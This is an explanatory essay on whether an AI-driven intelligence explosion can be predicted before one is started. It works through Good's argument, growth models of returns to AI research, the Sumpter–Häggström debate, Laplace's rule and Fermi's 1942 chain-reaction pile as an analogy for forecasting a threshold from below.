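# Can an intelligence explosion be tested in advance, or only by starting one?

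## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean for one to peter out?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems make the next round of improvements, and progress keeps accelerating, so that years of advances take months or less. In a fizzle, AI systems also improve AI, but each round adds less and progress slows. For decades both were speculation about machines nobody could build. Now, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The researchers also take seriously the prospect of full automation within a few years, meaning AI systems that can do every task in AI research without people.

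Researchers disagree about which outcome would follow and how anyone could find out. Some hold that the only way to find out is to run the process. Others think that facts about intelligence, research, and the physical and economic world could show the outcome beforehand.

### Good's argument

The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will then "clearly" occur. Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever advanced. The version everyone cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs like this:

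1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good's argument depends mostly on the repetition in step 4, which his text only implies. Suppose that on some scale of ability the first machine scores 100 and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in this series designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 120. Steps 1 to 3 all hold, yet there is no explosion. An explosion follows only if a smarter designer's extra intelligence produces enough extra improvement to keep the process growing, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

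In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment and treats its size as the open question. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had already identified the same step and called it the proportionality thesis. According to that thesis, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The series that stalls below 120 violates the thesis.

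In the 1962 essay, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" that would leave computers useful but uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but offered no evidence. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky set out three cases using a number from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor k. In a nuclear pile, k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. He used k as a metaphor for the return on using intelligence to make more intelligence.

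If k is below 1, the intelligence explosion fizzles out. The argument that k is below 1 starts from computer science, where many problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. If work w on self-improvement returns only log(w), reinvesting the gain returns log(w + log(w)), and the series converges almost at once. For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, reinvesting raises it to 6.915, and further rounds don't change the first three decimal places. In Yudkowsky's illustration, engineers build machines as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

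Yudkowsky calls the case where k is slightly above 1 "combustion." The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and it already consists of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds. Moving some of the thinking from brains to chips need not change this pattern, and any single AI system would be small compared with seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Combustion could still be fast, since Hanson's own forecast had the world economy doubling in a month to a year.

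An intelligence explosion is the case where k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly. People could never use the gains from agriculture, science and computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI system can do the equivalent by rewriting its own software or moving onto more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. On this argument, human economic history is a poor guide to what such a system would do, because it lacks the most direct form of reinvestment.

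Yudkowsky warns that these are points on a spectrum that combines several separate variables into one. The nuclear metaphor is also inexact, because a chain reaction with k fixed at any value above 1 doubles at a steady pace, while in an intelligence explosion the doubling time has to shrink.

### The growth rule

Most recent work therefore replaces k with a rule that economists developed for research in general. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning everything that makes AI better on a given stock of chips (algorithms, data, training methods), and let L stand for research labour. Then

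growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds things up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the pace of an unchanged workforce to about 71% of what it was.

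If the number of human researchers doubles at regular intervals, software settles into steady growth at the rate where added labour exactly offsets added difficulty. At that rate, the quality of AI software, A, doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research labour, L. Cumulative research effort doubles on the same schedule as the workforce, so λ/β is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. This ratio is called the returns to research effort, r.

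Once AI research is fully automated, the workforce consists of AI systems running on chips, and if the stock of chips is fixed, only better software can enlarge it. The research organisation Forethought illustrates this feedback loop with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two systems. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two systems take three months to write the six, and four systems take four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, two systems finish it in six weeks, and progress speeds up. Progress holds a constant pace if each doubling needs exactly twice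 as many papers as the one before.

In the growth rule, this makes L proportional to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows. An explosion that comes from better software alone, while the chips stay the same, is called a software-driven intelligence explosion.

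Take β = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, and treat growth as constant within each doubling. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last:

| r | λ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 12 months | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 63.4 |

The rows barely differ early on. Two doublings take about 22 months at r = 1.5 and about 26 at r = 0.5, and a rough measure of software quality could easily miss a four-month gap over two years. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone does not determine it. With β = 1 and λ = 1.5, r is still 1.5, but the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6.0 and 4.2 months.

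This form of the rule leaves out the computing power, or compute, that researchers need for experiments and for running AI systems. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes experimental compute as a second, fixed input. This scales λ down by a factor that reflects labour's importance in research, which lowers r.

A less visible difficulty is what A measures. If software needs less compute to run, the same chips can run proportionally more AI researchers, so L grows with A. If software instead becomes more capable, the chips run better researchers, and the model needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number rises in proportion to A, but call this assumption potentially questionable. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence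 Explosions* that when A stands for efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, and that a model of exploding intelligence is still missing. He thinks the labour version may serve as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. That seems reasonable, but it means that r gives only an indirect answer to Good's question.

### Never accelerating, or levelling off

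If the trend in the top row of the table continued forever, the doublings would come closer and closer together, and infinitely many would fit into about 75 months. Nobody expects software quality to become infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast, so r must eventually drop below 1 whatever its starting value. Every intelligence explosion peters out in that sense, so "peter out" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

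One possibility, the fizzle, is that progress never accelerates. AI systems take over the research, but r is below 1 from the beginning, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

An intelligence explosion that peters out may not look like a fizzle at the time. Full automation may speed research up once, because many more researchers are suddenly at work. Forethought estimated that this jump would bring software progress to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. At eight times the recent pace, a year's worth of software progress would take six or seven weeks, whatever r turns out to be afterwards. In its earlier analysis, Forethought described a fizzle with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that took one month, in which software still improved about thirtyfold in slightly less than a year.

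The other meaning is that progress accelerates for a time and then levels off, in which case the level it reaches is what matters. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks as a kind of algorithm, of the available training data, and of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and cannot predict a chaotic system. Some of these ceilings may be only a little above today's systems, and others enormously higher.

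He also describes a path on which progress stops accelerating well before it flattens. The generation time is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. As AI takes over the work, this time shrinks and progress accelerates. Once it can shrink no further, progress may continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and flatten only later as the software approaches its ceiling.

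Evidence about whether progress would accelerate does not show how far it would go. Forethought models the approach to a ceiling by lowering r by the same amount with every doubling of software quality, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.5. If the ceiling is 30 doublings away, about a billionfold improvement, r stays above 1 for ten doublings, and software gets a thousand times better before progress begins to slow. If the ceiling is nine doublings away, progress stops accelerating after three, when software is eight times better than at the start. Measuring r on the day full automation arrived would give 1.5 in both cases. Forethought estimates that the ceiling is 6 to 16 factors of ten away, and calls this an especially uncertain part of its model.

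### Direct trial and component evidence

There are broadly two ways to learn which of these outcomes to expect. One is a direct trial, which means letting AI systems run AI research and watching what happens. The other is to gather component evidence, which covers parts of the process and can be collected without running the whole: how quickly improvements get harder to find, how much a larger workforce helps, how long it takes to train a new system, and how far current software is from its limits.

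The returns to research effort, r, are the clearest candidate for component evidence. Forethought observe that r describes how software responds to research effort, and people supply most of that effort today, so anyone with good records of software progress and research effort can estimate r before full automation. Estimates so far fall on both sides of 1. An estimate carries over to full automation only if AI labour works in the rule as human labour did, and if the rule keeps the same form at speeds no research field has reached.

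Ord examines the second condition more closely. Whether growth would run away depends on returns along the whole path, but a measurement covers only part of it. He argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though returns above the threshold are still evidence for one and returns below it are evidence against. His point also applies to a direct trial. Three successively shorter doublings would show that progress had accelerated over that period, but not how high the ceiling is.

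In a note to his 1962 essay, Good recorded R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on artificial neural networks might be very misleading when the networks had too few components, much as a small model of a machine can behave differently from the full-size machine. A full-scale trial avoids that problem, but the process being tested is already running by the time the trial produces a result.

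## Why might running one be the only way to test it?

Few writers say outright that a direct trial is the only test. The closest is elsiejang1, in the early 2026 policy essay *Underdetermination at the frontier*. On whether AI research will accelerate itself or level off, the essay says that "no evidence can adjudicate in advance." It relies on a more cautious report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The report concludes only that it will be difficult to tell in advance from empirical evidence which outcome to expect, and it still calls for collecting that evidence.

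The full argument below is a reconstruction, which joins up points that several writers make separately:

1. Nobody has ever observed a process of this kind, so there is no record of how often such processes explode or fizzle.
2. The feedback closes only when AI systems do all, or nearly all, of AI research. Until then, people set the pace.
3. Behaviour below that threshold may not reveal behaviour above it.
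4. A good theory of intelligence could bridge the gap, but no accepted theory exists.
5. So only running the process can show whether it explodes or fizzles.

### How well the premises hold

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper on existential risk, counts this against the hypothesis, noting that after sixty years no AI architecture has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. But this is weak evidence if self-improvement becomes self-sustaining only when AI research is almost fully automated. Nobody had automated AI research in those sixty years, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected to see no explosion.

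The loop might stay open until AI systems can do computer science about as well as people, because they might add very little to their own design before then. Yudkowsky suggests that mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice, and that running an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) over itself repeatedly does not cause an explosion. He treats a similar limit on AI as one possibility, but guesses that a less able AI would be enough to close the loop.

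Today's AI systems already do more than the mice. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, but with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

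Partial feedback of this kind weakens the second premise, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how. They add up the routes by which better algorithms affect the amount of further improvement that researchers make each month. One route is direct, since past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through AI capability: better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more of the research. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress accelerates if

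direct effect + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → monthly improvement) > 1.

If β = 0.5 in the growth rule, the direct effect is 0.5. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 1%, and that this in turn raises monthly improvement by 0.3%. The total effect is then 0.8, and progress slows because the total is below 1. If the last figure is 0.6% instead, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. This condition doesn't depend on full automation, since the total could pass 1 while people still do part of the work, or stay below 1 after they have stopped. The threshold is in the strength of the feedback, which researchers can try to measure before anyone reaches the threshold.

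Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, but say it has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

That last point is the problem with measuring from below, because a reading of 9% today does not establish what the reading will be at full automation. Some of the people building these systems expect a sharp change. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One, at a leading AI company, described a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can reliably evaluate and rank its own answers, so human time is no longer a constraint.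 Another expected gradual change that people could watch as it happened, and complained of an "all or nothing view."

Toner and colleagues give a more practical reason why evidence from before full automation may be a poor basis for prediction. They arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting the direction of a research programme. Full automation requires AI to do the tasks on the top rungs, but data on those tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation. Their partial workaround is to time how long AI systems take to climb from each rung to the next. That assumes the upper rungs are spaced much like the lower ones, which is roughly what the two camps disagree about.

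A good theory could predict an intelligence explosion without anyone starting one. Enrico Fermi knew roughly when the first nuclear pile would sustain a reaction before his team started it, because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands cognitive algorithms, or how hard they are to improve, nearly as well. He didn't rule out prediction, though. Fermi needed precise numbers, but the question about AI is only whether returns on reinvested intelligence are above or below the threshold. Someone could know very little about how intelligence works and still have good reason to favour one answer.

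### The Sumpter–Häggström exchange

In October 2013, two mathematicians in Sweden argued about whether anyone could study this question scientifically. In a guest post on Olle Häggström's blog, *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, David Sumpter (2013) asked readers to imagine seeing their first wheeled chariot in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago. An imaginative onlooker foresees horseless chariots, tracks that cover the planet, and flying chariots with bombs that can destroy cities. The neighbours call this nonsense and tell the onlooker to get on with the harvest.

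In Sumpter's story the neighbours were right, even though the predictions came true, because a model should be judged by how probable it is given the data. A passing chariot gives the onlooker's model almost no support once you average over every value that each uncertain parameter might take. The same chariot gives decent support to the idea of a four-wheeled waggon, which the onlooker then builds. By "nonsense" Sumpter meant a model without this kind of grounding in observation. He wrote that science depends on repeatedly making models, testing their predictions against data and revising them. He said he didn't know whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

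Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He accepted Sumpter's account of science but denied that it ruled the topic out. Nobody in 2013 could directly test the claim that an intelligence explosion would probably happen around 2100, but the same was true of claims about the climate in 2100. Climate scientists deduce such claims from parts they can test, including the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the feedback from water vapour. In a footnote he added that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever tested whether a newborn baby would survive thirty minutes immersed in fuming nitric acid, yet well-established chemistry and physiology provide overwhelming evidence that it would not.

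Häggström took Sumpter to be arguing that an intelligence explosion was very unlikely because it was so much harder than tasks like building a robot that stays upright in a gust of wind. He objected that a much harder task need not be much less probable. For example, he had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts, and he put his chance of finishing the next one at 0.97, compared with 0.995 for completing its first 500 metres. He called himself agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

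Sumpter replied in the comments that he had never meant to call an explosion unlikely. He did give ground on the first point, agreeing that hypotheses lie on a spectrum, with climate science far ahead because it has more data. "Nonsense" marked a threshold on that spectrum, of the kind a research funder has to set. (The acid bath, he added, would fail at the other end, since its result was too predictable to be worth funding.)

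His main answer was that he could predict Häggström's half marathon because he had a model of running that had worked on Häggström and on many people like him. For an intelligence explosion, he did not know whether to start by modeling bioengineering, extrapolating the growth in computing power, or studying the programs that play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Each model would have many parameters that nobody could estimate. He would end up with a large number of plausible models, "some which predict an intelligence explosion, and some which do not."

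Häggström distinguished data that inform a model from data that conclusively establish the outcome, and agreed that nobody had the second kind. Sumpter said that he wanted the first kind, and that writers on the subject had too little of it. Darwin, by comparison, spent five years sailing round the world and talked to animal breeders before he sketched his tree of life. Häggström finally suggested that they disagreed about how much one can deduce from a given amount of data, and that he was willing to deduce more from it because the question was so important.

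I think most readers would agree that Häggström is right in principle, but the acid bath example makes predicting an outcome without a test look easier than it is. Chemists know what fuming nitric acid does to tissue, and it does the same to a baby's. With an intelligence explosion, the dispute is about what happens when the parts are combined.

Sumpter's chariot analogy has a weakness too. The onlooker predicted one of countless detailed futures, each of which deserved a low probability. But once AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress will either accelerate or not, and those outcomes can't both be improbable. If the data don't favor either outcome, there is no more reason to forecast a fizzle than an explosion.

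### No trial and no evidence

Häggström's distinction between informative and conclusive data also reveals a gap in the numbered argument. The third premise is that behaviour below the threshold *may* mislead, but the conclusion follows only if such behaviour carries no information. If it carries some, people without a direct trial still have evidence, though not proof, as is common in science.

Some of the parameters that Sumpter thought nobody could estimate now have estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a model in which AI systems become capable of more research tasks and also do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they already perform. He fitted both kinds of progress to recent data and ran many simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random each time. A software-driven intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the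 simulations.

This puts numbers on Sumpter's host of plausible models, and it hardly favours either outcome. Uncertainty about how fast AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether the explosion occurs. If the model's structure is about right, measuring that rate better could change the 49% substantially without any trial.

Much of the missing evidence is missing for ordinary reasons, such as companies not publishing their data, rather than because it could only be obtained by starting an explosion. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from benchmarks of AI capabilities, which may not reflect how far companies have really automated their research, and they propose measures that would. In a note on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026) calls the effect of more capable models on the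 rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and lists several things that could make an acceleration fizzle, including shortages of data and compute. In METR's view, the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming, and AI companies could release more of the relevant data.

### Could any observation count against it?

Critics sometimes charge that the hypothesis can never be proven wrong. In an old forum thread, *criticisms of intelligence explosion*, one commenter objected that a prediction spanning several decades with no clear milestones amounts to a wild guess. A participant in another thread, *Can AI going FOOM be "surprised" and revised*, said that a believer should be surprised by an AI of human or slightly greater intelligence that does not take off. This makes the hypothesis falsifiable, but getting that observation means building such an AI and seeing whether it takes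 off.

Toner and colleagues found that both camps could reconcile earlier observations with their own views. At the time of their workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress saw poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI systems automated more research tasks, the fast camp saw momentum. The slow camp replied that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner.

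In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, elsiejang1 connects this to the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that no observation tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions that a defender can always revise instead. In the essay's example, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the fault lay in Newton's theory.

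The example also supports the other side. The orbits alone could not show which assumption to give up, but astronomers could look for the planets. They found one and failed to find the other, and each search tested the background assumption by itself. The rival explanations of the mouse-and-keyboard problem can be tested the same way, by giving the models better tools and seeing whether they improve. If a camp has to add a new assumption to save its forecast each time an old one fails such a test, its case gets weaker, even if no single result refutes the forecast. In the essay's defense, the astronomers could wait for decades, while here the decisive evidence may come after the time for preparing policy has passed.

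Yudkowsky, who believes an intelligence explosion is possible, worried about one argument for it. Something smarter than people might find opportunities that nobody has thought of, so the returns to greater intelligence could always turn out larger than expected. He recognised that this argument seems impossible to defeat, and that such an argument would hold whatever the facts were. He insisted that his case was supposed to stand without it.

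His remedy was for each side to write its position as growth curves that relate investment to output, and to state which historical facts would rule out which curves. He expected this to yield a few yes-or-no answers at most. He also believed that history already rules out most regular curves that do not lead to an explosion. A sceptic who disagrees can name a curve that fits the historical record but still flattens, which gives the two sides something specific to argue about. For example, someone who believes AI will reach human level and then stop improving would need a curve that bends at just that point, and would have to explain why it bends there.

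### What a failed trial would show

Suppose somebody hands AI research over to AI systems, and progress slows. The trial tested one family of systems with particular data and a particular stock of chips. Progress might have slowed because returns on intelligence are low in general, or because those systems lacked one ingredient that the next design will have.

Yudkowsky says the second reading would be tempting if many different self-improving systems made long chains of gains and then all got stuck at about the same low level. A single very hard step would stop them all there, while general diminishing returns would not obviously stop such different systems at the same level. The first system to get past that step might find the rest easy. He had little confidence in this conclusion, which he drew from a complicated argument about evolution.

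A failure to start an intelligence explosion is stronger evidence when the AI is more able. Yudkowsky's most able example is an AI equal to John von Neumann that explores computer science more deeply and more widely than all previous designers. He would expect that system to start an explosion if one is possible at all, so its failure would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. A success would be less conclusive than it looks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, notes that gains over a few generations do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration.

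Arguably, many small trials have already failed to start an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky imagines a frontier with two dimensions, how intelligent a program is and how many possible designs it searches. A program crosses the frontier if no earlier program that was at least as intelligent searched as many designs. Each crossing might in principle set off an explosion, and none has. He weighs this record using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates chances from very little information. If an event has happened s times in n trials, its estimated chance on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

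Yudkowsky gives no figures beyond "much less than 50%" for the next crossing and a much higher chance for some crossing over the coming decades. To see how both can be true, suppose there have been 8 advances and no explosion. The chance that the next one sets off an explosion is 1/10, or 10%. If it doesn't, the chance for the one after is 1/11, then 1/12, and so on. The chance that 20 more advances all pass quietly is

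9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × … × 28/29 = 9/29,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. So the chance of at least one explosion in the next 20 advances is 20/29, or about 69%. On these numbers someone could correctly expect every single advance to fizzle and still expect an explosion eventually.

The figures depend on three assumptions: every advance has the same unknown chance of setting off an explosion; given that chance, the advances are independent; and before the first advance, every value of the chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. A sceptic should reject the third, since it gives no weight to the possibility that an explosion cannot happen. If the sceptic starts instead with even odds that it cannot, and keeps all three assumptions for the case where it can, then after 8 advances without an explosion the probability that one is possible falls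 to 10%. The next advance then has a 1% chance of setting one off, and the next 20 together have about a 7% chance, a tenth of the original figure from the same record.

How to count advances is also a choice. If we divide each of the 8 into ten smaller ones, the chance for the next small advance is 1/82, or about 1.2%. For the next 200 small advances, which cover the same ground as the 20 large ones, it is about 71%. The long-run figure barely changes, but the chance for "the next advance" means little unless an advance has a defined size.

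Treating all advances as alike also conflicts with the second premise of the only-test argument. If the feedback closes only near full automation, none of the 8 advances could have set off an explosion, so they were not trials. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance that the first real one leads to an explosion, which is just the starting assumption. Deciding whether the past failures count as evidence requires knowing roughly where the threshold lies, and estimating that takes component evidence.

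## How have scientists predicted processes that nobody had yet run?

In autumn 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago set out to start a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which nobody had done before. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. This feedback sustains itself if the multiplication factor, k, of the reactor, then called a pile, reaches 1. Enrico Fermi, who led the work, had good reason to think before the trial that his pile would reach that threshold.

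### Small piles

A pile loses some neutrons when its materials absorb them without splitting an atom, and others when they escape through its surface. Absorption depends on what the pile contains, while escape depends mostly on size, because a bigger pile has less surface for its volume. So physicists distinguish the k of the material, which is what an infinitely large pile would have, from the effective k of an actual pile, which is lower. If the material's k is below 1, no pile made from it will sustain a reaction, however large.

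The Chicago group could measure the material's k in piles far too small to sustain a chain reaction. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the method. The group stacked uranium and graphite in a column about 2.5 metres square and 3 metres high, put neutron sources near the bottom, and measured how quickly the neutron intensity fell towards the top. If k were exactly 1, fission would replace every absorbed neutron, and leakage alone would cut the intensity to 37% every 58 centimetres. The same drop took 62.7 centimetres in one column and 64.5 in another with better graphite, so fission was producing more neutrons than the material absorbed. These distances correspond to k values of 1.032 and 1.039. A similar test of uranium metal, which was scarce, gave 1.07.

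The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with participants, reports that Fermi's team built thirty small piles before the full-size one. The small piles indicated that a large enough pile would work, but left its exact size uncertain. Fermi planned a sphere and put it inside a tent of balloon cloth, so that his team could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, if the pile fell short. They never needed to, because the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for, according to the U.S. government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Fermi later calculated that the small piles had given a value of k, the neutron multiplication factor, that was too low by about 0.003 or 0.004.

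### Finding the critical point from below

His team avoided overshooting because they took readings as the pile grew. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a training handbook, explains the principle with a reactor whose k is 0.6. If 100 neutrons enter it, they produce 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22, and after about ten generations none are left. Now suppose that a source adds 100 fresh neutrons in every generation. The dying chains overlap, and the population settles at

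100 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …) = 100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250.

In general, a reactor below the critical point multiplies its source by M = 1/(1 − k).

| k | M | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |

M rises steeply as k approaches 1, so it is hard to extrapolate. But 1/M equals 1 − k, so it falls to zero at the critical point. Operators add fuel or withdraw a control rod (which absorbs neutrons) one step at a time, let the neutron level settle, plot 1/M, and extend the line to zero. They don't need to know the source's strength, because they can divide the first count rate by the current one.

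In one of the U.S. Department of Energy handbook's exercises, an operator pulls out a rod two inches at a time. The detector starts at 50 counts a second and then shows 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and 500. Dividing 50 by each of these gives 0.91, 0.75, 0.58, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.10. The predicted critical point is where a line through these ratios reaches zero. A line through the ratios at two and four inches puts it at about 13 inches, as does a line through the last two. The forecast was therefore about right by four inches, when the count rate had risen by only a third. However, a line from the starting point through the first ratio would have put the critical point at 22 inches, because the first two inches of rod had less effect than later ones.

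The operator also has to wait for the neutron level to settle. This usually takes a minute or two, but it takes longer the closer the reactor is to the critical point. An operator who takes a reading too soon gets a count that is too low, and so overestimates how far away the critical point is.

Fermi's source was the uranium itself, which emits a few neutrons spontaneously. Every night his team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. Even if the material's k were exactly 1, a larger pile would give a higher reading, in proportion to the square of its radius. He therefore divided the squared radius by the reading and watched for the result to reach zero. The last column of the table shows where a straight line through each pair of successive rows would have put the critical layer.

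| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius² ÷ reading | Forecast critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57. A straight-line forecast made halfway up would have put the zero point seven layers too low, and the forecast became accurate only as the pile neared the actual layer. The error was on the safe side, because it would have made the builders careful too early, but it occurred even though the physics was simple and the measurements were clean.

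### The trial, and the threshold that the readings could not show

During construction the team kept cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons, inside the pile. On 2 December 1942 they took out all but one rod and then withdrew the last one in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, and *The First Reactor* reports that Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another foot and told the physicist Arthur Compton, "It will not level off." The count kept rising, and the pile reached about half a watt before the reaction ended.

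Yudkowsky introduced his metaphor with this pile, and most of his figures match Fermi's report, including the critical layer and an effective k of 1.0006, but two are less certain. He says the neutron level doubled every two minutes, whereas Fermi gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the cadmium removed. Fermi also mentions a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which may be the source of Yudkowsky's figure. Yudkowsky's run time of 28 minutes fits a start at 3:25 and a stop at 3:53, but a footnote in *The First Reactor* changes the official start to 3:36.

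The pile's reaction grew slowly, partly because k was only 1.0006 and partly because some neutrons came out late. Nearly all the neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, come out almost instantly. The other 0.6%, by Yudkowsky's figure, come out seconds later, when fragments of the split atom decay. Counting prompt neutrons alone, the pile's k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the delayed ones. That wait lengthened the average generation. At a k of 1.0006, a neutron population needs about 1,155 generations to double, so if it doubles in a minute, an average generation lasts about a twentieth of a second.

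If the effective k, counting delayed neutrons, rises above roughly 1.006, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. The neutron population then doubles in a small fraction of a second, according to an early Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*. The Chicago pile was closer to this threshold than its gentle start suggests. Fermi's figures imply an average k for the material of about 1.054, so leakage lowered the finished pile's k by about 0.053. Leakage is inversely proportional to the square of the radius. By a rough calculation, the full sphere Fermi had planned would have had an effective k of about 1.009 with every absorber out, which is above the threshold.

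The readings taken during construction did not reveal this second threshold. Below the critical point, the steady neutron level is the same whether the neutrons arrive promptly or late, so the plotted line falls to zero without showing what happens just beyond it. Fermi knew about the danger because he understood fission. Yudkowsky remarks that students in Chicago would have been in danger in 1942 if Fermi had merely trusted the trend to continue, or had piled on bricks to see what would happen.

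### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Some processes can't be started gradually, unlike a nuclear pile, which can be built one layer at a time. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of the explosion might make nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the fire would spread through the whole atmosphere. Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind," according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

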